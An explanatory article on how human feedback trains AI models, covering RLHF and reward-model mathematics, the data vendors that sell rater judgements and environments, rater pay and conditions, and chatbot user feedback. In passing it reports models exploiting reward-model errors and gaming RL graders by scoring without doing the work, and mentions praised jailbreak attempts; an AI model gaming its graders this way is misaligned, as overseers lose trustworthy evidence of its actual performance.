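# Who controls the human feedback that trains AI, and what the alternatives are

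## What is feedback data, and who makes the decisions in it?

Feedback data are recorded human judgements of an AI model's outputs, which developers use to train or evaluate models. A developer is a company or institution that trains general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Language models gain most of their knowledge in a first stage, called pretraining, by learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions, refuse dangerous requests or admit ignorance. Developers train it to do these things in a later stage, called post-training. Much of post-training consists of training the model on somebody's judgements of which of its answers are better.

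The best-known way of doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the kinds of answers favoured by raters, the people whose judgements are recorded. Some raters are paid, usually through a data vendor, a firm that recruits people to produce feedback data or tasks and sells the result to developers. Others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. Their judgements are a small amount of data compared with the pretraining text, but they determine much of how a model behaves towards all its users, so it matters who picks the raters and what question they answer.

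### One prompt, from answer to update

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole procedure OpenAI used to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Both models are long obsolete, but the procedure is still the one to learn first. One of the paper's sample prompts is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career".

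Before anyone compared the model's answers, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Suppose the resulting model answers the career prompt twice. Answer A gives five brisk steps the user can take this week. Answer B also gives five ideas, but the first is to see a doctor, since lost enthusiasm can be a symptom of depression.

A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, which is called a preference comparison. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is quicker because a ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI gathered these rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate that answer. The reward model can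 then score answers that no person has read.

In the last step, the main model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human judged anything at this stage. A penalty for differing too much from its starting version kept the main model from learning to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

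Human feedback had a large effect for the resources it took. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times its size. The last training step for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and about 40 contractors provided the feedback.

### From comparisons to scores

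The reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that a rater who sees both answers picks A. r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that only differences count, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A high score therefore means only that raters would probably choose the answer over the alternatives on offer. The answer may still be wrong, and so may all the alternatives.

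The developer trains the reward model to produce scores that fit the raters' comparisons. For each comparison, the developer computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is close to zero if the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one and large if it scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one. The developer then adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. If a fraction q of raters picks A over B, the average is smallest when σ(r_A − r_B) = q, so the gap between the two scores, r_A − r_B, is the vote share expressed as log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)).

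A vote share among whom? Suppose the raters come from two groups. In group X, 80% prefer the brisk answer A; in group Y, 30% do. If X supplies 80% of the judgements, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of the comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in favour of A. If X supplies only 20%, A wins 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%, and the gap is ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41. Now B scores higher. Nobody in either group has changed their mind and nobody has miscounted, but the choice of raters has reversed what the model learns. (The switch comes when X's share of the judgements drops below 40%.)

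The final training step can then exaggerate the result. Under the basic objective that Ouyang and colleagues used, ideal training would multiply the starting odds of A over B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, then with β = 1 the trained model would give A 70% of the time in the first case, which exactly matches the raters' vote. With β = 0.2, it would give A about 99% of the time in the first case and about 12% in the second. So when the penalty is weak, the model almost always gives the answer that a modest majority of raters preferred, and users who side with the minority hardly ever see the answer they prefer.

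How much of this happens in practice depends on how far people disagree. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To test whether the model had learned only the tastes of particular contractors, the researchers split them into five groups, trained reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for raters whose judgements were in the training data. But all the contractors had passed the same screening, so the test shows that members of a narrow pool can stand in for one another, not whether they can stand in for the public. Groups X and Y would probably agree on how to fix a spreadsheet formula, but they might disagree on the career prompt.

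The formula also assumes that each answer has one stable worth. *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying Lambert's textbook lists several things this leaves out. Preferences drift, even during labelling, and they depend on framing. On complex questions they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. They also have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one number.

### The decisions inside a collection

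Before raters make the first comparison, someone has to choose them and make several other decisions. InstructGPT is a convenient example because Ouyang and colleagues were candid about their choices.

- Which prompts? OpenAI drew mainly on what customers typed into its online test page. More than 96% of the data was in English. For most of the project customers got access from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, so the prompts leaned towards the company's own circles.
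- Which raters? The contractors came through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers on a trial task, and so had filtered for people who judged as the researchers did.
- Which instructions? The researchers wrote them, and ruled on hard cases in a shared chat room. For the training data they put helpfulness to the user first; for the final evaluation they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Wording of this kind leaves traces. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, and the researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility.
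- What does the rater see? Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, complains that alignment research tends to treat the rating screen as an implementation detail, although the screen affects the quality of the data. InstructGPT's raters couldn't see the setting in which an answer would appear. Anthropic's early raters could mark how strongly they preferred one of two answers, on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, training reduced each mark to a plain win or loss.
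- How to combine disagreement? To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons. Much disagreement therefore never showed up in the data as disagreement, and the reward model averaged over whatever did. The researchers themselves doubted that the average is the right target where a text disproportionately affects a minority, and suggested giving that minority's raters more weight.
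- Who owns the data, and who may see it? Vendors' standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish what it has bought, Lambert warns. As of 2026 he knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data together with the methods of collection.

Raters' judgements make up the data, but raters make none of these decisions. The developer makes nearly all of them. The vendor influences recruitment and the terms of the contract, and customers influence which prompts are available, mostly without thinking of this as a say in how the model is trained. OpenAI's researchers said that they had aligned the model to their contractors' preferences, to their own and, indirectly, to those of customers, and that they did not claim these were the right people to ask. They added that no one can train a single system that matches everybody's preferences at once. Any proposal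 for wider participation faces the same problem, because opening the process changes who settles disagreements but doesn't remove the need to settle them.

### What still depends on human judgement

Explicit feedback is any deliberate rating, such as a paid comparison or a user's thumbs-up. Developers infer implicit feedback from behaviour. For example, a user who immediately rephrases a question was probably unhappy with the first answer. Since 2022, developers have also moved much of the judging away from people, or at least away from the moment when a model produces an answer.

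With AI feedback, a model judges the answers instead of a person, often under written principles. A judge model could read both answers to the career prompt under the principle "prefer the answer that better protects the user's health" and choose B. The human decision is then the choice of principle. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. Developers have not made public how they now divide the work between people and judge models, and Lambert writes that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown.

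A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check of whether the model succeeded, such as a software test or a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem, so nobody has to give an opinion at the moment of scoring. This works well where success is clearly defined, but it can still miss things. A researcher at a young AI lab told Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the research institute Epoch AI, that many programs may pass the same tests while some are better engineered than others. The tests won't catch that difference unless the person who wrote them thought of it.

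For tasks with no single right answer, developers can use a scoring rubric, a checklist that a judge model applies to each answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way and argue that a checklist is easier to inspect than the reasons buried in a reward model. The best version in *Rubrics as Rewards* did up to 28% better, in relative terms, on a set of questions from HealthBench, a test of medical answers, than training on simple ratings along a scale. (The research comes from Scale AI, which sells data to developers, so a repetition by someone else would be worth having.)

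With a rubric, groups X and Y still disagree, but now about how many points each criterion should get. Suppose the rubric for the career prompt gives 2 points for offering five ideas, 3 points if the user can start on all of them this week, and w points for mentioning that the cause might be an illness. Answer A gets 5 points and answer B gets 2 + w. If the author of the rubric sets w at 2, A wins; at 4, B wins. In ordinary RLHF, a few dozen contractors at least had a vote on which answer was better. Here one person decides by choosing w, although anyone with access to the rubric can see that choice.

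Much recent training takes place in reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is a simulated workplace or task with a scoring rule, in which a model practises and receives grades. For example, a model might have to build a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a grader would compare the result with a reference solution. Barber and Denain found that these automatic grades still require plenty of human work. People who know the field write the tasks, and another person may have to solve a task blind to show that it is possible. Engineers repeatedly review the graders, because models find ways to score highly without doing the work, such as looking up a fix in a later version of the same code. Several interviewees called quality control, and managing the people who do it, the main obstacle to growth.

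People also choose which tasks the environments cover, much as they choose which prompts to judge. One founder said that the labs look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable, and for that reason expected office tasks in companies to boom. Filing an expense report easily meets that standard, but advising someone who has lost heart in a career probably doesn't.

Plain preference comparisons are also still in use. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the report on capabilities and safety released with the models) has a two-sentence section on the workers it engages through data platforms. They do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour), according to Anthropic. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which follows the European Union's template, lists preference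 data from reinforcement learning, chats that users reported with the thumbs and feedback buttons or otherwise agreed to share, data from employees' use of internal models, and synthetic text from other models. The summary does not give the number of judgements or the share that came from machines, or describe the people who made them or the instructions they followed.

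## Who buys and sells paid human feedback?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgements of about 40 contractors. By July 2026, one data vendor, Mercor of San Francisco, was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which cites Bloomberg. Most of this money comes from a few developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have bought from the large vendors. So have newer American companies, such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, and about half a dozen Chinese ones.

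The list of vendors is longer and changes faster. Scale AI, founded in 2016, was for years the best known. Surge AI competed with it by recruiting more selectively, controlling quality more tightly and paying better, according to the feature article *Feeding the machine*. Mercor started in 2023 as an AI-powered hiring platform and now uses similar methods to find and vet specialists who can teach a model. Handshake draws on a network of people with doctorates, and Turing, Labelbox, Micro1 and AfterQuery sell to some of the same customers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a November 2026 investigation of the trade, puts the number of vendors in the dozens.

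Vendors still sell preference comparisons, which *Feeding the machine* calls a crude signal, but developers now also buy worked solutions, scoring rubrics and reinforcement-learning environments. Published revenue figures combine all of these, so nobody outside the companies can say how much developers spend on comparisons alone.

### Billings, and what the vendors keep

Companies in this business report "revenue" in different ways. Gross revenue is everything customers pay the vendor, including what the vendor passes on to contractors. A run rate, or annualised revenue, scales up a recent period (often a month) to a full year, so a fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue in any actual year.

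Mercor took in $614 million gross in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That puts 2025 at about $360 million. The research firm Sacra gives a run rate of $760 million for the end of 2025, more than twice as much. The two figures can both be right, because a run rate projects revenue from a recent period over a full year.

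The best year for comparing Scale's and Surge's revenue is 2024. Scale's was $870 million, according to unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say*, and Surge's was reportedly higher.

| Vendor | Amount | Period | What the number measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | Revenue for the year | Reuters |
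| Surge AI | Over $1 billion | 2024 | Revenue for the year | *Feeding the machine* |
| Mercor | About $360 million | 2025 | Gross revenue, worked out from the 2026 figure | The Information |
| Mercor | $614 million | January–June 2026 | Gross revenue | The Information |
| Mercor | $2 billion | Mid-2026 | Run rate, from its chief executive | Outlook Business |
| Mercor | $3 billion | End of October 2026 | Run rate, outside estimate | Sacra |
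| AfterQuery | $100 million | 2026 | Annual recurring revenue | ChinaTalk |

The table suggests that the biggest vendors each bill roughly between several hundred million and a few billion dollars a year. It can't be used to calculate market shares, and no audited shares exist. Its figures come from leaked documents, unnamed sources, a chief executive's post and outside estimates. They cover different years, and several sizeable vendors are missing. Some developers may also employ raters directly, and vendors' revenue would not include that spending. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Reuters in June 2025 that many AI labs wanted to hire labellers in-house.

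Contractors reportedly receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills developers, and Mercor has to cover its staff, computing and profit from the rest. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the leaked documents, gives Mercor's gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) as about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At 33%, the $614 million would leave Mercor with roughly $200 million.

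Mercor expects that margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. To reach those levels, it would have to raise its prices, pay contractors a smaller share of its revenue, or offer more products that it can make once and sell repeatedly.

### How far Mercor depends on a few buyers

Mercor earned roughly $560 million in the first half of 2026 from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. That was about 91% of its revenue, with the other $55 million coming from all other customers. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. How much each foundation model maker pays isn't public, so it is unclear whether Mercor could survive losing any one of them.

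On 30 March 2026 a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data, allegedly including contractors' personal details, video interviews with experts and source code. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the data was allegedly on sale for $1 million on non-exclusive terms, when Mercor was paying contractors over $1.5 million a day to produce such material. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared that the thieves had learned how developers build their models. It is unclear how much training data or process detail got out. Mercor, investigating its own breach, called the effect on customer and contractor data "very limited".

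Meta's suspension became indefinite, yet Mercor's sales kept rising. In July, Foody put the run rate at $2 billion, double the level of four months before, so most of the increase came after the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed. On 10 November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Mercor could therefore do without one very large buyer, at least while demand was growing this fast. It is unclear what would happen if two or three left at once, or if they all decided to do the work themselves.

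Mercor says it will become less dependent on foundation-model makers. It told investors that AI start-ups and large companies in other industries would together bring in more revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share would fall below a third by 2030. Its fundraising documents list financial firms such as Citi and Blue Owl as customers. But companies raising money tend to make optimistic forecasts, and a fall from 91% to under a third in four years would be very large.

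In July Mercor also bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs reinforcement-learning environments. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) flags a possible conflict of interest, because Foody had already invested in Deeptune himself.

Mercor finds the raters and handles their pay, but nine-tenths of its income depends on foundation-model makers. It therefore has little reason to recruit groups of people or ask questions that those customers don't want.

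### Meta takes 49% of Scale AI

Scale AI fared worse in 2025, because several customers turned away from it in the same week. Its core business also depended on a few customers. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google, the largest, spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Google bought human-labelled training data, including data for the models behind Gemini, its competitor to ChatGPT.

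In June 2025 news broke that Meta was taking a 49% stake in Scale. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, which implies a price of about $14 billion for Meta's share, as much as the whole company had been worth before. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, was to move to Meta with a few colleagues and take a leading role in its AI work. Meta was trying to recover from the disappointing reception of its Llama 4 models, released that April.

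Google talked to several of Scale's rivals that same week and sought to move its key contracts elsewhere. Microsoft was also backing away, and xAI was looking to leave. OpenAI's position was less clear, since sources said it had decided to pull back months earlier, but its finance chief said it would keep using Scale as one of many vendors. Google had also been trying to spread its work among more vendors for over a year, so the deal sped up a move that had already begun. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment. Reuters was reporting plans, so its account doesn't show how much of the $200 million eventually moved.

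It matters who owns a data vendor because a developer has to show the vendor what it is working on to get useful judgements. Scale's customers often shared proprietary data and prototype products with it. Even an order for work can reveal a developer's priorities. If Google orders several thousand tasks in which a model has to find mistakes in tax returns, anyone who sees the order can guess that Google's model is bad at this and that Google thinks it is worth fixing. After the deal, Meta would own almost half of the company that received such orders and would employ its former chief executive. Five sources told Reuters that competitors feared exposing their research priorities to Meta in this way. Customers started to move away from Scale without waiting for a leak to happen.

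Scale's rivals benefited. Handshake's chief executive said that demand had "tripled overnight". Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year, and Turing's chief executive said that the leading labs now saw a vendor's neutrality as essential. All three had an obvious interest in saying so, but their customers' behaviour is consistent with their claims.

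Two sources said Google could also leave quickly because of how data-labelling contracts are structured. So a developer can probably replace any one vendor fairly easily, although it still needs some vendor or raters of its own. A vendor that loses its neutrality may lose its largest accounts within months, so vendors have a strong commercial reason to keep each developer's work secret from the others, which also keeps it secret from the public.

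### What a contract buys

The price of human feedback depends on what the rater has to know and on who else may buy the result. In 2025 a single expert annotation could cost as much as $100. At that price, one annotation for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data would cost about $3.3 million. Google planned to spend at least that much at Scale in a week, but few university research groups could afford it.

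An environment takes more work. ChinaTalk gives the example of one that teaches a model to make better PowerPoint slides. The vendor has to build a working copy of PowerPoint and hire people who make slides for a living, such as management consultants and designers, to write a rubric or grade sample presentations.

For coding tasks, vendors buy companies' code repositories, including the bugs and engineers' fixes. An AI developer gives its model the code as it stood before a fix and tests whether the model can find the bug.

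Once the vendor has built such a product, selling another copy costs almost nothing. The product also loses value as models improve, since a model that already makes good slides has little to learn from it. The vendor therefore wants to sell to as many customers as possible, as soon as possible. Datasets made for repeated sale are called off-the-shelf datasets, and they are especially profitable.

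A developer that wants exclusive rights to a product has to compensate the vendor for lost sales to other developers. American developers may pay up to four or five times the normal price for exclusivity, according to ChinaTalk. Those rights cover only the product, so the vendor's staff can still use what they learned from making it, such as which rubrics failed and which tasks were too easy, when they build something similar for a competitor.

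Lambert warns about contract clauses that forbid buyers to publish the data they have bought. These clauses make commercial sense because a vendor would struggle to sell a dataset that an earlier buyer had posted online. But they also mean that a developer that wanted to open its data to public scrutiny would first have to negotiate, and presumably pay for, the right to do so.

### Sales to Chinese developers

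The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to industry sources cited in *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, an article in Forbes's Bosnian edition. Documents that Forbes obtained list Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing among the sellers, and Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that sell to Chinese labs. It also puts the total at roughly half a billion dollars, though it may be repeating Forbes's figure.

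Half a billion dollars among six labs is an average of about $83 million each. Google alone planned to spend more than twice that with Scale alone in 2025. The trade matters much more to some vendors than to others. Chinese customers reportedly supply half of AfterQuery's $100 million in annual revenue, but only about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. (Mercor took in $614 million in the whole half-year, so 2% of one quarter is at most about $12 million.)

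Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, according to data that ChinaTalk obtained. Forbes and the research firm SemiAnalysis name Tencent, Z.ai and Moonshot AI as customers of Surge, whose website advertises environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". That is a selling point because many environments on the market are poor, and testing them takes computing time. Chinese labs have reportedly bought the same products that OpenAI and Anthropic bought, assuming they must be good.

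Some Americans want to stop sales of training data to China. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China but has no comparable limits on training data. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that the government could use existing law to block the sales. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market campaign group, wants targeted restrictions and closer scrutiny of federal contractors that have Chinese customers, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). Surge, for example, has worked for the US Air Force and Army. Tencent, reportedly also a Surge customer, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies but disputes that label.

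The campaign group also claims that the purchases have made Chinese systems competitive with American ones. That is hard to establish, because Chinese labs also train their models on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice called distillation. ChinaTalk, which is worried about the data sales, says it is unclear whether the training stage that uses distillation or the one that uses environments contributes more.

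Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two Mercor competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, also criticised it for selling training data to Chinese clients, and that Foody denied his company was helping those clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more clients there, including Chinese developers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

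American developers have less control over paid feedback than it appears from outside, because developers in rival countries can buy much of the same data if they can pay for it. Researchers, regulators and citizens' groups that only want to know what the models are learning usually can't afford the data, and the usual terms of sale would prevent them from publishing it.

### Who the raters are, and how vendors treat them

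Vendors used to need large numbers of people who could read two answers and pick one, but they now advertise for specialists. Mercor pairs AI developers with engineers, lawyers and doctors, and says that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Recent job listings in the industry have also been for chefs, archivists, police sergeants and wildlife-conservation scientists. Bianet's article *Humans in the machine* describes the workers as a mix of professionals who have lost their jobs or fear they will, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

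OpenAI's researchers chose InstructGPT's contractors themselves, but in the process Bianet describes, an AI avatar interviews applicants by video and assesses the technical depth of their answers and how they speak, including pauses and filler words. Mercor claims to accept 1–2% of applicants. On Reddit, people with doctorates complain that they can see no pattern in who gets through. Rejected applicants aren't the best judges of a selection process, but nobody outside the company can check whether this kind of interview favours some accents, personalities or opinions. Any such preference would bias the feedback by affecting who gives it.

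The largest vendors are American, but many of their workers are elsewhere. ARI (2025) gives the example of Sapien, a company based in San Francisco that employs labellers around the world, particularly in China, where the government supports the industry with low-interest loans and cheap offices.

Surge's platform for raters, Data Annotation Tech, has paid around $30 an hour. Mercor was paying its workers $1.5 million a day around the time of the breach. If that money went to the 30,000 people who work for it each week, the average worker earned about $350 a week. At that average, the lawyers and doctors must be working part-time, and a few people probably earn a lot while many earn little.

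Workers complain less about the hourly rate than about how suddenly the terms can change. Bianet reports that "Victoria", a freelance communications expert, took on work for a leading AI lab through one of these platforms after her main client cut its budget. Soon after she started, the lab sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues got no pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time, which increased competition for tasks. We can't tell from her account how common this is, but it suggests that raters who lose pay for taking too long will spend less time thinking, and that the reward model will learn from their hurried judgments.

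Workers have made broader claims in California lawsuits against both Scale and Surge, alleging unpaid wages and misclassification. Misclassification means treating people as independent contractors when the law would count them as employees, with rights such as a minimum wage and overtime pay. *Feeding the machine* reports the suits but gives no outcome.

"Victoria" is a pseudonym because her contract contains confidentiality clauses. Such clauses protect the developer's plans, which Scale's customers worried about exposing to Meta. They also stop raters from telling the public what they were asked to reward, and probably make it harder for raters to organise.

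In China, two large developers, Alibaba and ByteDance, have set up their own expert platforms, called Siriser and Xpert. They recruit teachers, engineers, architects, writers and others to turn their real work into training examples. A task, such as assessing a company's profitability or drafting legal advice, can take hours and pays 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $74), according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). In June 2026, China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to become more deeply involved in this kind of work.

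The developer and the vendor on these platforms belong to the same company, so Alibaba doesn't have to worry about whether Siriser is neutral. The company that decides what to ask the experts and how much to pay them also deals with them directly, without an outside firm. The platforms keep broad rights to reuse the experts' work commercially, so a teacher who sells a lesson plan for 300 yuan has no say in which models are later trained on it.

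## What do developers collect from their own users, and who else can see it?

Developers pay vendors heavily for expert judgements, but they also get ratings from their chatbots' users for free. *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, a post by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds shared data networks, reports that by mid-2025 ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, who sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If only one prompt in 10,000 led to a rating, OpenAI would receive 250,000 ratings a day, more than seven times the number of prompts in InstructGPT's entire ranking dataset.

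### How a reaction becomes a training signal

Suppose a ChatGPT user types in the career prompt, gets answer A (the five brisk steps), and presses thumbs-down. OpenAI learns that something was wrong with A but not what would have been better. The reward-model formula needs two answers to the same prompt, so OpenAI can't apply it to this rating alone. It could instead train a model to predict which answers will get a thumbs-down, or ask paid raters to compare the rejected answer with alternatives. Cooper and Zafiroglu's *Constraining Participation* (2024) describes a similar approach for GPT-4, in which OpenAI took ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers, added labelled comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

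ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. This is an ordinary preference comparison and fits the formula unchanged. The retry button can also produce a comparison. In 2023, when users requested a second answer, ChatGPT asked them whether it was better than the first, worse or the same. A retry without a rating is weaker evidence of a preference, since the user may have liked the first answer and wanted more ideas.

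Developers can also learn from edits. If a user asks for a resignation letter and rewrites the second paragraph inside the product, the developer can treat the rewritten letter as preferred to the original. A complaint in the chat can be even more informative. If a user responds to advice with "I've tried all of those, I'm just exhausted", the developer learns why the answer failed and can have a model write a better one to train on.

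Users have a big advantage over paid raters, because they know what they wanted and may later find out whether the advice worked. But they get no instructions and choose when to rate. A user who gets a pleasing but false answer may well give it a thumbs-up.

### What ChatGPT's buttons let users say

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about the feedback they had given. They recruited respondents through social media, AI forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users in general. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, 63% were men, and 41% had already used AI or data-science tools before ChatGPT.

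Of these respondents, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had rated a regenerated answer, and only 29% had written a comment. People with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write one. Those who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe their own use of ChatGPT, report a fault or suggest a feature. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the reasons the researchers listed.

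The researchers then asked what the interface makes easy, hard or impossible. A person has to prompt ChatGPT before rating anything, so people who are affected by it but don't use it can't give feedback. Users rate answers alone, with no place to discuss them with one another or respond as a group, and they can't change a rating after sending it. They can say that one piece of health advice was bad, but the interface has no option for saying that ChatGPT should give less health advice, or more.

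Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that this design steers people towards comments on performance. That is plausible, but they can't establish it from the survey because they had no group using a different design. Perhaps most people who open a comment box want the tool to work better.

About 17 of the 152 respondents who had written comments (11.2%) said they had heard back from OpenAI. Nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that OpenAI had dealt with their reasons for writing, probably because they couldn't tell. By May 2024, ChatGPT was responding to a thumbs-down with a list of ready-made complaints instead of the text box it had previously opened. A company can count ready-made complaints more easily, but they give users less room to report a problem the company hasn't thought of.

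A user with a broader complaint would struggle to find the right person to send it to. In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) searched the websites of Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and found that none named the staff, managers or directors accountable for responsible AI.

### Feedback inside the conversation

Users also judge answers without pressing a button, such as by writing "that's wrong". In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for such remarks in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange and kept 223 after dropping those that were offensive or not in English. Of these, 77 contained feedback, 101 instances in total. Users repeated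 or rephrased their request in 37 instances, pointed out a mistake in 31, and asked for something the answer should have included in 24. Only nine instances were praise, which makes sense because users may get a better answer by complaining but not by saying thank you.

To collect more, the researchers gave the open model Mixtral a description of each kind of feedback and asked it to mark the relevant passages. In the conversations they had labelled by hand, it marked 134 passages and correctly identified 58 of the 101 real instances. More than half of the passages it marked were therefore wrong by the researchers' labels, although they thought many of these mistakes were debatable. They extracted about 174,000 examples from the full collection.

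They then trained three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had seemingly praised. For each model, a human judge compared 100 pairs of answers, one from the trained version and one from the version that had only been pretrained. For the largest model, Mistral-7B, the judge preferred the trained version 77% of the time. But almost any chat data might improve a model that has only been pretrained, so they trained another copy on the same number of random conversations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the copy trained on praised answers beat the pretrained model 78% of the time, and the copy trained on random conversations beat it 75% of the time. With two other judge models, the difference was four and six points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on chats of any kind, and selecting the answers users had praised added only a few points.

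In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of those messages. But praise was a poor guide to quality. In the LMSYS conversations, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many were attempts at jailbreaking (talking a model into breaking its rules), and users praised the model for going along. A developer that rewarded every praised answer would also reward answers that break the model's rules.

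Liu and colleagues also tried to learn from complaints. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained, had the stronger model GPT-4o-mini rewrite the failed answer with the complaint in view, and trained small models on the rewritten answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen prompts. They ran this comparison four times, using two small models and two sources of chats. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 short two-part questions, the models trained on the rewritten answers scored higher in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions, they scored lower in all four, in one case 31.8 against 56.2. This may be because models trained to guess at users' unspoken wishes followed explicit instructions less closely.

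Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini are weak by today's standards. A current model would probably extract feedback more accurately, but users who praise bad answers would still be a problem. The title of *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) suggests that a judge model could not find all the same faults without users.

Liu and colleagues used old conversations partly because they lacked logs from newer models. Outside researchers have to test their ideas on chats that are years old, but a developer has logs from every model it runs and can test the same ideas on fresh data.

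### Who may train on the chats

Much of the feedback is in the text of conversations, so a company's rules on chats also cover that feedback. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in force in May 2025. By some estimates, these companies together had nearly 90% of the American chatbot market.

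All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. Some kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to train on children's chats and on customer data from their other products. Ordinary users would have found it hard to work this out, since OpenAI alone spread its rules over at least six documents.

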